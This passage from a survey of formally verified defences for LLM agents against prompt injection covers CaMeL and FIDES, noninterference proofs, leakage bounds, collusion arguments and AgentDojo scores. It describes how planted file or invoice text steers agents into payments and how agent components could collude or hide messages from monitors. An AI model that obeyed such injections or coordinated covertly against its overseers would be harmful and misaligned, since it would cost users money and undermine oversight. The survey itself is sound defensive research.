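| Smallest possible *ω* | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

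Here *ω* adds up to exactly one, so the lists are compatible. Runs that failed to finish could account for all the differences between them. If the second email instead gave "yes" with probability 0.3 and "no" with probability 0.6, *ω* would have to add up to at least 1.1, and the program would fail the test.

Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition, which required equal probabilities among the runs that finish, but this was wrong. A program might answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability, but for one email get stuck whenever it would have answered "yes". That email affects only whether the program finishes, yet the chance of "no" among the finished runs rises from one half to one.

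Their definition also limits how much can leak. The statistical distance between the two lists (half the sum of the differences between their entries for finished runs) cannot exceed the average probability that the program doesn't finish. In the table, both are 0.15. If the program always finishes, the lists must be identical. The bound is looser for an agent whose own label checks often stop it.

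The model's ability makes no difference to the proof, which uses a second interpreter that skips any reasoning the model does about hidden text. Garby and colleagues define this interpreter so that it skips a computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer can see, and replaces it with an empty value. Two starting points that differ only in hidden values give the same results in this interpreter, because it never computes with those values. It also finishes at least as often as the real interpreter. Its list of probabilities can therefore serve as *ω* for both starting points.

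### Endorsement

In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent has a quarantined model sort an email into one of a few categories, then uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The mail function accepts only trusted subject lines, so the program must first relabel the category as trusted with the `endorse` instruction. The email can then change a trusted output, and no proof can rule out that influence.

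A theorem can still protect secrets. Garby and colleagues split each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. Endorsement can lower the first but not the second. Their second theorem, insulated TIPNI, states that

*if IMaximal(m), then TIPNI(m)*

where *IMaximal(m)* describes an observer who can see trusted and untrusted values alike and is limited only by secrecy. For such an observer, secret inputs cannot affect public outputs, apart from whether the program finishes. This holds even if an attacker chooses every untrusted input and the program endorses all of them. But the theorem does not prevent an endorsed account number from sending a payment to the attacker.

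An endorsement has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted program-counter label, so an attacker cannot gain trust by planting an email that gets the model to write `endorse` into its code. But if an earlier endorsement has already made the email's text trusted, code built from that text runs as trusted, and its own endorsements take effect. To break such chains, Garby and colleagues offer a wrapper that marks every endorsed value and prevents it from being endorsed again. In this version, generated code cannot use the unrestricted endorsement instruction. They have not yet formally defined what the wrapper guarantees.

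A second wrapper endorses only values from a fixed list, which suits categories. If the model returns anything else, the value stays untrusted and later checks reject it. The wrapper resembles FIDES's exception for small values, but each endorsement has to be explicit in the program, so a reviewer can find it. The limit on the total flow still needs a formal proof.

Neither wrapper can check whether an account number is the right one. In Garby and colleagues' banking agent, the planner writes the endorsements into its program before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a particular file, the planner may endorse the account number it will find there. The user's decision to rely on that file justifies the endorsement. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the final decision to ordinary code. A model may suggest a file path or a time interval,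 but the suggestion stays untrusted until trusted code has put it into standard form, checked it against trusted data, and approved it for one particular field. This works well when there is trusted data to compare it with, such as a list of files in a repository, but there may be none for a stranger's account number.

### What the computer checked

Garby and colleagues wrote their definitions, proofs and interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A third theorem shows that the probabilities of the interpreter's results match those in the definition, provided that the model's responses follow the probabilities assumed for it. The theorems therefore describe the program that runs the agents. This closes the gap between design and code that worried Goguen and Meseguer, except at the network call to the model, which Lean treats as an unknown function.

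*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' stored memory, also has integrity theorems checked in Lean, but it leaves more to human judgement than the proof above. The match between the Lean version and the system described in the paper rests on a written argument, and a few cases have only a conventional proof.

The LLMbda theorems have a comparable limit when the agent interacts with the outside world. The language represents tools and data sources as parts of the program, so sending an email changes a value inside it. Garby and colleagues say a better model would handle interactions with external tools. The difference matters for termination because the theorem compares final results, while a real agent may send several messages before it stops, and an observer who receives them can learn how far the agent got.

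### Verdicts on dual-model agents

Brijesh Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* replaces noninterference with a comparison to the reference agent described earlier, so that a disclosure the user wanted does not count as a leak. The real agent is relatively secure only if, for any two possible secrets an attacker can distinguish by attacking it, some input also lets the attacker distinguish them with the reference agent. An assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting passes this test even if a planted instruction triggers the reply, because an honest request would have produced the same reply.

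Dongol applied the test to small dual-model agents and verified the results in Isabelle, another proof checker. In the basic example, the plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and sends that reply to the attacker. The attacker decides how the quarantined model answers, and the answer may depend on everything in the query, including the notes. The notes and anything computed from them carry tags, modelled on CaMeL's, that mark them as private.

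| Agent | What the attacker can see | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | Messages sent | Leaks | The model can quote the notes in its reply |
| Tags | Messages sent | Secure for every behaviour of the quarantined model | The monitor refuses to send any reply based on the notes |
| Tags | Messages sent, and the contents of refused requests | Leaks | A refused reply can reveal the notes |
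| Tags, with a plan that branches on the model's answer | Messages sent | Leaks | Each branch sends a fixed public message, but the notes can decide which branch runs |

The first verdict confirms that the dual-model pattern protects the list of actions but not the data in them. The second verdict is the strongest, but the monitor also refuses the honest reply, so no message reaches the attacker. A monitor that refused every request would also pass, so Dongol stresses that developers must check separately whether an agent can still do its job.

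The last row shows branch steering used to reveal a secret. The tags follow the data in each message, and both messages contain only public data, so the monitor allows them. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this channel by also adding tags for the conditions under which a step runs. Dongol modelled only the normal mode and left the strict one for later.

These verdicts cover only leaks of information, so they don't rule out an attack that makes an agent delete a file without revealing anything. The quarantined component is also modeled without any memory of the contents of earlier queries. Each answer depends on the current query and on a state that advances with the number of steps, so the second verdict would not automatically apply to a component that keeps notes between queries.

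Dongol also points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose the reference agent lets a stranger guess a secret and replies only "right" or "wrong", while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets, some guess to the reference agent would tell them apart. The real agent fails a stricter version of the definition, which requires the reference agent's inputs to be independent of the secrets.

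Another of Dongol's theorems covers a simpler defence for agents with a single model. If the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call, and does so before the model reads any untrusted text, then every plan is relatively secure. The theorem assumes that the attacker sees messages but not their timing, and that each injection makes one call on the fixed schedule mentioned earlier. The order matters because a model that loses its mail tool just after reading an email can still obey an injection before the tool is removed. An agent that has to reply after reading the email cannot use this defence for its mail tool.

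Dongol produced the Isabelle proofs with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Isabelle checked each proof, so its validity does not depend on how it was produced. Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions describe the right system, so people had to compare every definition and theorem in the paper with its counterpart in Isabelle.

### Dependencies the tracking misses

Even a system that tracks conditions as well as data can miss a dependency, as in a classic example that J. S. Fenton first described and Denning turned into ordinary program code. A program sets a public flag to "true", then changes it to "false" only if a secret condition holds. If the condition holds, the second line runs, and a monitor watching the program can mark the flag secret. If it does not hold, that line never runs and the monitor has nothing to mark. The flag stays public and "true", so anyone who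 reads it learns that the condition was false.

The monitor misses the information because it examines only what the program does, and the information is conveyed by a branch the program skips. The compiler that Denning and Denning described avoids this problem by examining both branches before the program starts. Garby and colleagues found the flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which raises a variable's label only on the branch it takes. They also found that a program could make untrusted text appear trusted by inserting it into a longer string. The agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* inherit the problem with skipped branches, and the paper lists a sounder interpreter as future work.

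One remedy, from Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan, is to stop the program when a branch that depends on a secret tries to change something public. In the example, the run then ends before the flag changes. The LLMbda calculus needs this rule only for the conversation, because its other values never change once created. Stopping the program can itself reveal the branch's condition, but this leaks at most one bit per run, which a termination-insensitive theorem permits.

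CaMeL tracks data inside its interpreter, but the interpreter runs inside an ordinary, untracked Python loop that starts a new attempt when a plan fails. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop passes that fact to the next attempt without a label. Even if each run satisfies a theorem that permits a leak of only one bit, a series of runs can reveal much more. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the problem, but this gives no formal guarantee.

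Garby and colleagues put the loop inside the tracked language, but an error caused by untrusted data then makes every later version of the plan untrusted. Their agent therefore writes and corrects its plan using simulated tools, whose responses it can trust, before running the finished plan on real data. An error in the real run does not lead to a new plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a cruder remedy in which agents never retry failed plans, so they cannot correct ordinary mistakes.

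### Timing and error signals

A proof can cover every label and still omit something an attacker can observe. Costa and colleagues leave timing and the length of network packets outside their model. Dongol includes timing in some of the verdicts. In one example, Alice must approve the exact text of every message before her agent sends it, and each approval allows one message. Planted text makes the model try to send her private data, and the monitor allows this only if the data matches the approved reply. The attacker receives the same message either way, so the agent is secure against someone who sees only messages. But when the data matches the reply, the message goes out one step early, so someone who can measure the delay learns that they match.

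Errors can reveal information in a similar way. In the tagged dual-model agent, an attacker can harmlessly learn which tool the monitor refused, as long as the contents stay hidden. In another of Dongol's examples, the tool's name can reveal a private setting even if the contents stay hidden, because whether the monitor allows the call depends on that setting. The remedy is to make refusals invisible from outside, including in public logs and error messages.

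*Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes remedies for three ways CaMeL's interpreter can leak confidential data. First, the number of times a loop runs can depend on that data, and an observer can count the resulting requests. The interpreter could set a fixed limit on the loop to reduce what the count reveals, combine the requests into one, or ask the user to confirm them. Second, an exception, which interrupts a program when something goes wrong, can reveal that a confidential condition held. The paper proposes instead returning an ordinary value that records success or failure, and making both paths follow the same steps in the same time. Third, the timing of operations can leak data. The interpreter could extend each sensitive operation to its longest possible duration, run tool calls on a fixed schedule, and deny untrusted code access to precise clocks.

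The paper reports no tests of these measures. They may also add long delays for language models, which usually take longer to write longer answers. Hiding the difference would mean always waiting for the longest answer allowed. Adding random delays takes less time but only makes the signal noisier, and an observer may be able to average out the noise over many runs.

### What a theorem leaves out

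**Permitted outputs.** A theorem about labels does not cover the content of messages that the policy allows. FIDES can let an agent send untrusted text to a trusted recipient, and that text may mislead the person who reads it. Relative security limits only what an injection adds, so a plan that sends too much even without an injection still satisfies it. However, Dongol shows that if the reference agent reveals no more than Alice's calendar, a relatively secure agent reveals no more than that either. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that checks labels before data leaves an agent, and states that the runtime does not control what a recipient does afterwards. If the recipient is another agent, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* would require that agent to treat the delivered text as untrusted again.

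The proofs assume that data is labelled correctly. Like Microsoft's framework, the LLMbda interpreter treats unlabelled values as trusted and public, so its theorem gives no protection against planted emails if a developer forgets to label the inbox. A label can also be wrong because someone has misunderstood the source. Dongol gives the example of Alice's calendar, which she may think of as her own data even though outsiders can write in it by sending invitations.

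A mistaken endorsement has the same effect as a wrong label, except that the program records it. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their basic language stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing anything. Their tests included 1,296 attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in only two. Both times, it replaced the contents of a file whose payment instructions the user had told the agent to follow. Without endorsement, the agent blocks that attack, but it also cannot pay the bill when the file is genuine.

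The theorems describe values, labels and conversations, but not the shared processors, networks and model servers that real agents run on. For instance, the proofs don't cover the processor's cache, which leaked the secret in Smith's timing example. Dongol lists seven conditions that the surrounding software must meet, including that every tool call must pass through the monitor and that a new session must erase everything the model has kept from untrusted text. An agent with direct access to a browser breaks the first of these two, and an agent that retrieves memories from earlier sessions can break the second. Developers have to establish such conditions for each installation by inspecting and testing the software that runs there.

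## Theoretical arguments about small leaks between components that can reason

Most agents that are useful let a little information cross the boundary. FIDES lets its planner read a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, and Garby and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a hidden input affecting whether a run finishes, which can reveal one bit. Designers accept such leaks because they are small. Whether a small leak is harmless depends on who sends it, who receives it, and what the receiver can do with it.

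### Counting bits

A component that chooses one message from *M* possible values can send at most log₂ *M* bits, so a field with sixteen values carries at most four bits. A series of *n* such messages can take *Mⁿ* forms, so it carries at most *n* log₂ *M* bits, even if the component adapts each message to the ones before it. *M* has to count everything the receiver can observe. For example, a yes-or-no answer that may also fail to arrive has three possible values and can carry about 1.6 bits.

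These figures are upper limits. To measure how much a particular program reveals, researchers used to rely on mutual information, which averages the leak over all cases. Smith argued in 2009 that this average can mislead. For example, one program holds a random 64-bit secret and publishes all of it if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise publishes the number 1. The mutual information is only about 8.2 bits, yet an adversary learns the whole secret one time in eight. Another program always publishes the last nine bits of the secret. Its mutual information is slightly higher, at 9 bits, but the adversary's chance of guessing the whole secret is only 1 in 2⁵⁵.

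Smith proposed min-entropy leakage instead, and Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces the definitions. They begin with vulnerability, the probability that an adversary guesses the secret *X* correctly in one try:

*V(X) = maxₓ P[X = x]*

After seeing a message *Y*, the adversary makes the best guess for that message. The expected chance of success is

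*V(X|Y) = Σ_y P[Y = y] · maxₓ P[X = x | Y = y]*

and the leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

*leakage = log₂ ( V(X|Y) / V(X) )*

Suppose a patient's file contains one of 1,024 equally likely diagnosis codes. Before any message, a guess succeeds with probability 1/1,024. If a component truthfully answers whether the code is in the first half of the list, the probability doubles to 1/512, so the leakage is one bit. If the component fills in a field that divides the codes among sixteen categories, the probability rises to 16/1,024, and the leakage is four bits. The leakage is the same when the categories differ in size, so answering "Is it code 7?" also leaks one bit by this measure, although the answer is nearly always no and the mutual information is only about 0.01 bits.

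A language model may give different answers to the same question, so its leakage depends on probabilities. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, quotes a formula for the most that any such channel can leak, whatever the adversary believed beforehand:

*capacity = log₂ Σ_y maxₓ P[y | x]*

Each possible message *y* adds at most 1 to the sum, so *M* possible messages give at most log₂ *M* bits, however capable the model is.

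In some exchanges, the information leaked grows much more slowly than the number of messages. Mestel proved that when two users interact through a deterministic finite-state machine, the information one can pass to the other grows either linearly or logarithmically with the length of the exchange. A component that can answer yes or no at each of 1,023 steps can send 1,023 bits. If it can only raise a single alarm, at one of those steps or never, it has 1,024 options and can send only 10 bits. Mestel calls logarithmic growth "safe" and linear growth "dangerous", and gives an efficient algorithm for telling them apart. In an agent, the machine would be the software at the boundary, and the isolated model would be one of its users. The theorem covers any strategy that user might follow, so it does not depend on the model being simple.

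### What a bit is worth

Min-entropy leakage assumes that the adversary gains only by guessing the entire secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) replaces this assumption with a gain function, which assigns a value to each possible guess about each possible secret. An adversary can then gain by guessing one property of the secret, or by guessing close to it.

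They also proved that, for every gain function with values between 0 and 1, a channel with a capacity of *C* bits multiplies the adversary's expected gain by at most 2^*C*. Four bits, for example, can multiply it by at most sixteen. A leakage bound therefore restricts what an adversary gains, but only in proportion to what the adversary could expect without the leak.

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how little this ratio may reveal. A system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and publishes the password of one user chosen at random. For an adversary who wants the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For an adversary who needs only one password, from any user, it rises from about 0.001 to 1. The leakage is 10 bits in both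 cases. Alvim and colleagues therefore also measure the difference between the two probabilities, which is almost zero in the first case and about 0.999 in the second.

The sender in this example is a simple program that picks what to leak at random, and there is still a gap between the number of bits leaked and the harm they cause. That gap can only widen when the sender picks deliberately.

### The strategic confinement argument

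Schroeder de Witt begins with Lampson's example of a service that bills a customer, but assumes that the program calculating the bill is complicated and proprietary, so the customer can neither inspect it nor run it herself. She can tell only whether a bill looks plausible. That rules out masking, and her only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, which is the capacity of a bill multiplied by the number of bills. The argument's first premise is that some capacity like this remains as long as the service is useful.

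The next premise is that the service and its owner can both reason, and that they know many of the same things about the world. This can let them make the same choice without discussing it. For example, two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city, and have not agreed on a place, might both go to the main railway station. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point.

The argument also holds only if some short piece of information accounts for most of the possible harm and both parties know which piece it is. Schroeder de Witt's examples include whether someone is likely to default on a loan and whether they belong to a protected category.

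If all this holds, the service only has to send the answer across the boundary, without telling the owner which fact it is reporting. Limiting the number of bits then no longer usefully limits the harm.

In a medical record of 10,000 bits, one bit might state whether the patient has a diagnosis that would make an insurer refuse to cover her if it found out. A program that leaked one bit at random would pick the diagnosis one time in 10,000, and the insurer would not know that it had. A sender that shared no expectations with the insurer would need about 13.3 bits to identify the bit's position and one more to give its value. If both already expect the diagnosis to be the fact worth sending, the sender needs only the one bit that gives the value, and the insurer can do as much harm with it as with the full record.

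Schroeder de Witt accepts that one can compare this to ordinary data compression, with common knowledge as the codebook, and notes that classical confinement already allowed for any code. He also acknowledges that research on gain functions had separated leakage from harm. In that research, however, an analyst decides in advance what the adversary values, while strategic agents can look at the data and choose for themselves which fact would have the greatest effect.

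His final premise is that systems of learnt agents meet this description, partly because nobody can fully specify or certify such agents. He adds that developers cannot rely on training to remove the problem, since they find it hard to rule out harmful behaviour when they combine a joint goal with a rule against passing information. Experiments in which language models coordinate without an agreed plan give some support to the premise about shared expectations, but they do not show that two components of a working agent would agree on the most damaging fact in a confidential file.

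### When a small leak still means a small harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the older inference from a small leak to a small harm:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge or experience to single out the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them, meaning the average number of bits needed to report it.

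The condition on capacity is easy to meet when harm is spread over many facts. If a thief values 1,000 passwords equally, a leak of 10 bits gives away one of them, or a thousandth of the total value. If the secret is a random 128-bit encryption key, a leak of one bit still leaves 2¹²⁷ possibilities. The sender's ability to reason does not help here, because no bit of the key matters more than the others. The sender can still leak the whole key in 128 one-bit messages, so the limit has to apply to the total and not just to each message.

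The same condition is hard to meet when one fact matters most, and harder still when that fact is rare. A diagnosis that applies to one patient in a hundred has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, while a component that returns one yes-or-no answer per patient can convey up to one bit, about twelve times as much. Mestel's logarithmic systems do not necessarily meet the condition either, since the single alarm in the example above could carry ten separate yes-or-no facts.

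A channel that meets the condition may still allow considerable harm. Suppose the diagnosis is equally likely to be present or absent, so its entropy is one bit, and the channel delivers the wrong answer 11% of the time. Its Shannon capacity, the long-run rate at which it can carry information reliably, is then about half a bit. The insurer cannot be certain, but it will be right 89% of the time instead of 50%. Schroeder de Witt elsewhere sets a stricter standard, under which the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact. He concludes that when the sender is strategic, meeting this standard requires removing the channel, not just narrowing it.

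The argument does not apply where the capacity is zero, because the sender then has no capacity to concentrate. Aarhus University's slides describe noninterference as the special case in which nothing leaks. The proofs in the previous section therefore still hold for whatever they cover, but their exceptions become more important. For example, a theorem that ignores whether a program finishes may still let a component leak one bit per run by choosing whether to make the run fail.

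The argument also requires a receiver that can do something harmful with the information. In Lampson's problem, the receiver is the service's owner, whom the customer doesn't control. Inside an agent, the receiver may be a fixed program that files a document in one of two folders. Such a program shares no expectations with the sender, and the bit has only the effect the programmer gave it. The bit can still cause harm if someone outside the agent can see which folder the program used.

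*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Testing each component alone would then miss the problem. The paper also warns that even an observer who can read every message may be unable to tell coordination from harmless interaction. It presents this as a threat that the structure of such systems makes possible, and says that researchers have not yet widely observed such threats in practice.

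### Whether stronger models help the defender as much

One objection is that the defender can use capable models too. A more capable monitor can interpret messages more accurately, run more thorough tests and find more hidden channels.

Schroeder de Witt replies that the two sides do not benefit equally. In his view, the defender mainly gets better at monitoring, testing and reducing capacity, while the agents get better at using whatever capacity remains to coordinate their actions. They can disguise a message so that the monitor misreads it. They can also authenticate their messages, which prevents an overseer from testing for a secret channel by posing as a participant. Cryptographers have shown that some hidden channels are undetectable under stated assumptions about what the two parties share and how much computation an observer can perform.

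Those results concern an observer who only watches. Schroeder de Witt notes that none of the schemes guarantees that a message will survive a monitor that deliberately alters it, although he expects agents to partly overcome this limitation. Boundary software that reduces a free-text reply to a yes or no is such a monitor, and it does not have to detect a message hidden in the wording because it discards the wording.

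The reply also leaves out some of what a stronger defender could do. Capable models can help developers write and check proofs, as Claude Code did for Dongol, and so remove some channels completely. They can also help redesign the receiving component so that it can take fewer harmful actions. Schroeder de Witt himself recommends designing systems to limit the harm that undetected communication can cause. His asymmetry is more convincing as a warning about defences that depend on watching a channel than as a general prediction about which side will benefit.

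### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

The strategic confinement argument depends on components cooperating against the people who run them. Eric Drexler thinks that designers can prevent this, even with components far more capable than people. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates a case that he says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish around 1990. Many researchers assume that advanced AI systems would inevitably collude. Drexler argues that collusion depends on conditions that designers control:

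| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few components have to take part | Many have to take part | Have several different systems propose answers |
| It works even if some refuse | A single refusal defeats it | Add critics and auditors |
| The components have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict | Reward some for finding faults in the others' work |
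| Any two can communicate | Information flows through a few narrow channels | Connect only the components that need to be connected |
| They interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little | Use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier problems |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation | Give each one only the information its task requires |

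Drexler points out that developers already have practical reasons for many of these choices, because using different systems produces better proposals and using critics catches mistakes. He concludes that a group of systems can be trustworthy even if none of its members is.

Drexler argues that some combinations of unsafe parts are safe. This is compatible with the warning from Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that safe agents can form an unsafe system. In practice, we need to know which kind of combination a particular agent is.

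Critics reply that sufficiently intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if they could all gain by it. They might do so without exchanging messages, by predicting one another's reasoning and cooperating with those they expect to do the same. Giving the systems different goals may not prevent this, because two systems with different goals may both prefer an even chance of achieving them to being switched off. Only exactly opposite goals would remove every opportunity for a bargain, and nobody knows how to train goals that precisely.

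Drexler answers that this reasoning assumes intelligence comes in agents with lasting aims of their own. A system that answers one question and keeps nothing afterward has little opportunity to bargain. He also claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing one that fails does not refute him. But his claim is of limited help to a developer, who needs to know whether a particular arrangement works.

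Other objections concern the systems people build. Copies of one model have less reason to betray each other than separately developed models do, and they may support each other's errors without planning to. Drexler would count several copies as one source. Even language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they share a lot of knowledge. This shared knowledge weakens the last row of the table, and it is the kind of background from which Schelling points arise.

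Agents built on the dual-model pattern satisfy some of Drexler's conditions. The channel between the models is narrow, and the quarantined model can start fresh for each question. But there are only two models, and the pattern allows a developer to use the same one for both roles. Drexler's argument is strongest for large and varied groups, so it is weaker for a pair.

Drexler's argument also applies better to lies than to leaks. If five systems have to agree on a false answer, one honest critic can expose it. A leak needs only one sender and one receiver, and other honest components don't stop it unless one of them detects the message. Adding components may increase the risk, because five components form ten pairs that might communicate, while two form only one. For leaks, the useful parts of his list are narrow channels, differences between the models and the absence of memory.

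### What the exception for small values is worth

FIDES makes an exception for yes-or-no answers because they are unlikely to carry an injection. This reasoning holds up well as models become more capable. A quarantined model that can return only "true" or "false" cannot fit an instruction in its answer, however persuasive the model would be in a longer message.

A quarantined model that can only answer yes or no can still choose which answer to give. Suppose the planner asks it whether an invoice is genuine and will pay if the answer is yes. Text planted in a forged invoice can make the quarantined model answer yes, and that one bit can lose the user the whole payment. If the planner is instead deciding whether to mark a message as urgent, a wrong answer wastes only a moment of the user's attention. In both cases, with everything else held fixed, the answer leads to one of two courses of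 action, and the harm cannot exceed that of the worse one. A developer can examine both courses and require the user's confirmation for the dangerous one. This limits harm directly by restricting what the agent can do, instead of inferring the harm from the number of bits.

The method stops working as answers accumulate, because nobody can examine each course of action that twenty answers allow. A developer who relies on the exception therefore also needs to limit the number of answers per task, which FIDES's type labels do not do. Longer values, such as the 30-character function names mentioned earlier, use up such a limit very quickly.

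The kind of component that receives the answer also matters. In CaMeL, an answer can only select a branch already in the program, whereas the planner in FIDES reads the answer and then decides what to do. Each answer still leads to one of two courses of action, but nobody has specified them in advance. Joint training or stored memory could also give a series of answers a meaning hidden from reviewers. Developers can make this less likely by training the models separately and clearing their memory between tasks.

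The exception is much less effective at protecting secrets. FIDES's example concerns an untrusted but public source. Suppose a developer applied the same rule to confidential medical files, asking whether each file contained an invoice and letting outsiders see what the agent did next. A quarantined model under an attacker's control could use its answer to report a diagnosis instead. Schroeder de Witt's condition about shared expectations would offer little protection, because the attacker's planted text could tell the model which fact to report, so the two would not have to arrive at the same choice independently. The model would not have to be especially capable either.

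Testing would catch some of this. If half the files contain invoices regardless of the diagnosis, a model that always reported the diagnosis would be wrong about half the time, and a developer could notice by trying it on files with known answers. A model that did this for only one patient would probably pass. Making the agent's visible behaviour the same whichever answer comes back is more dependable, because it removes the outsider's channel instead of narrowing it.

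## Benchmark tests of isolated agents under attack

Researchers test isolated agents by giving them simulated tasks and planting attacks in the data. These tests address two questions that proofs leave open: how much useful work an agent can do, and how well its developers handled the parts that the proof assumes are correct, such as labels and endorsements.

### AgentDojo

Most of the published scores come from the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt", and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gives 629 attacked runs.

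AgentDojo has since grown. *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy listed in the US government's data catalogue, added office attacks that steal data in bulk, and the main version adopted them. Costa and colleagues counted 36 attacker goals in 2025, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs. Two papers that report AgentDojo scores may therefore have used different attacks.

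Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the workplace afterwards, for example by checking whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. Besides the attack success rate, the benchmark measures utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, with or without an attack.

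The standard attack is a fixed message telling the agent to complete the attacker's task before the user's. In 2024 it worked better on more capable models, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried. Some newer models mostly ignore it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it succeeded in only 0.3% of runs against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. A low attack success rate on such a model is therefore weak evidence that the isolation around it works.

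### Scores of the isolated agents

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, which reads every tool result directly. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, because the planner could still open hidden text and act on it. None succeeded with the checks on. AgentDojo's code had counted three successes there, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and rejected them. In such cases, the code sometimes scored an attack as successful although the policy had blocked the tool call.

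Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels in this test were unusually complete. A developer protecting a real mailbox doesn't know in advance where attacks will arrive. The result is therefore good evidence that the checks work on correctly labelled data, but it does not test the labelling.

Other researchers have rerun CaMeL on the benchmark. In *SecureClaw* (2026), no attack succeeded in 629 runs, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks without an attack. *MetaPermit* (2026) attributes much of CaMeL's low attack success rate to runs in which neither the attack nor the user's task succeeded. In 4,706 of these 5,581 runs, the agent made at most two tool calls before it stopped, and an agent that does so little is safe from many attacks for that reason alone.

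Both papers present systems that compete with CaMeL, which needs some preparation to do well. Its planner writes the code to handle each tool's output in advance, so it needs the output's format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* added the formats, as CaMeL's designers had done in their own tests. A rerun without the formats would underestimate what CaMeL can do.

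Garby and colleagues tested their LLMbda agent on the 16 banking tasks and nine banking attacks. They ran each of the 144 task-attack pairs three times with each of three models, and two attacks succeeded in the 1,296 runs. They also reran CaMeL on the same tasks with two of the models. The table shows results with GPT-5.2 for the banking tests and GPT-4o for FIDES.

| Agent | Workplaces | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
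|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, checks on | All four | 50% on average | 0 |
| CaMeL, rerun in *SecureClaw* | All four | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL, checks on | Banking | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks off | Banking | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| LLMbda agent | Banking | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

CaMeL's banking rows have fewer attacked runs because not all of them finished.

Most of the banking attacks never reached the label checks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain, so it fails against any agent that plans before it reads. The labels matter only in the other 47 pairs, and even a perfect record on those is statistically compatible with a true resistance rate as low as about 92%.

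Two of the supposedly easy attacks got through CaMeL when its checks were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model, which plans the task, didn't have those instructions in advance, so it wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, and the file's text determined which branch ran. Whoever wrote the file therefore controlled the agent, even though the program came from a trusted request and the quarantined model had no tools. The privileged model's skill undid the isolation here, since a less inventive planner might have failed the task and stayed safe.

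### How two attacks succeeded without contradicting the theorem

Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent came from the same pair, in which the attacker replaces the payment instructions in a file the user has told the agent to follow. The planner had endorsed the file's payment details before reading them, so they passed the payment tool's label check.

Garby and colleagues' main theorem does not cover endorsed data. Their theorem for programs that endorse data protects only secrets, and this attack revealed none. Both theorems therefore hold even in the run where the money is lost. To stop the attack, the agent would have to judge that the request in the file looks suspicious, which labels do not indicate.

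Other systems fail on the same payment case. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported two successful injections in their own tests. One was the payment case, which the designers placed outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's code counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

### The price of isolation

Turning on CaMeL's policy checks cut the number of completed banking runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with another model, MiMo-v2.5. The margins of error are wide because there are only 16 different tasks, but the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the tasks require a payment or an account change based on something the agent has read, which the checks forbid.

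The checks added little measurable security. With them off, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs across the two models, and with them on, none did in 588. Planning first provided nearly all the protection against these attacks. The checks could still help against an attacker who knew the design, because such an attacker would target values and branches, which the checks cover and the standard attack mostly ignores.

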